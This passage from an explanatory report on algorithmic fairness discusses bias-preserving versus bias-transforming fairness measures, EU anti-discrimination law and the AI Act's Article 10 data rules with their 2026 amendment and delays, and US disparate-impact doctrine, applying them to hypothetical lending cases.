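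Several critics wanted the city to work on other problems. In 2022, the advisory council had asked it to drop the experiment, and one longtime member said the real problems were rising living costs and the duty to document every change in circumstances. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. This resembles Mayson's idea because a false positive would mean an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts suggests preventing fraud, and dealing with the deeper causes of discrimination instead of optimising a model afterwards.

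### Accurate data in European and American law

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) connect fairness measures to European law in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a predictor that reproduced every label would always satisfy it, as with error-rate parity and calibration. They call a measure "bias transforming" if such a predictor could fail it, as with statistical parity. In case 3, a perfect predictor would approve 80% of A and 70% of B, which satisfies error-rate parity and calibration but fails statistical parity.

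They argue that European non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so an organisation that relies on a bias-preserving measure should have to justify it. The division between bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures is useful because it shows that a model can pass error-rate tests by copying an unjust situation. But it doesn't identify which gaps are unjust. Statistical parity would "transform" the gap that comes from religious giving just as it would one that comes from theft.

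Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Accurate data help a lender show that its model is appropriate, but they don't show that it is necessary, because the lender might be able to protect itself from losses in a way that excludes fewer people.

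The EU's AI Act adds data rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for their intended purpose. A recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, specifies that this covers labels. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure, which could reveal that a hospital is using costs to represent illness.

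These requirements fit cases 1 and 2 well. In case 3 the file has no errors, so the lender would have to look at another part of Article 10, which requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them. They must take particular care when a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as when a police force sends patrols wherever it has recorded the most crime. Article 10 doesn't say whether an accurate record of an unjust difference counts as a bias, so the answer depends largely on whether using the record would break discrimination law.

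Checking for such biases often requires data on ethnicity or health, which European privacy law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, moved the exception for this purpose from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and widened it. The exception already let developers of high-risk systems use these data to detect and correct bias. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems. All of them may use the data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must delete the data after correcting the bias. The article creates no duty to look for bias outside the high-risk category.

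The same amendment postponed the main rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay covers systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. So as of December 2026, Article 10 doesn't yet bind the third lender. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

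Developers will need those standards. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticizes the law for leaving them to guess how much effort to find and reduce bias is enough. It proposes a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measures developers can calculate from a dataset without outside information. The profile could show which files need a closer look. But it couldn't distinguish case 2 from case 3, where the files are identical, unless the developer added an assumption about which records to trust. A standard that required only calculations on the file would have the same weakness.

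American law allows people to challenge a decision because of its effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break civil rights law with a neutral requirement that excludes more members of one race, and Congress wrote this "disparate impact" rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An employer can defend a requirement as job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. Accuracy is therefore a strong but incomplete defence. If the same rule applied to the third lender, an applicant in B could accept that the savings model was accurate and point to the rent records as an alternative that would let the lender approve more of B and make fewer mistakes.

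The federal government has retreated from enforcing the rule. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lenders, doesn't spell out a disparate-impact rule. Regulators read one into it, so they can withdraw it without Congress, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to do so in November 2025.
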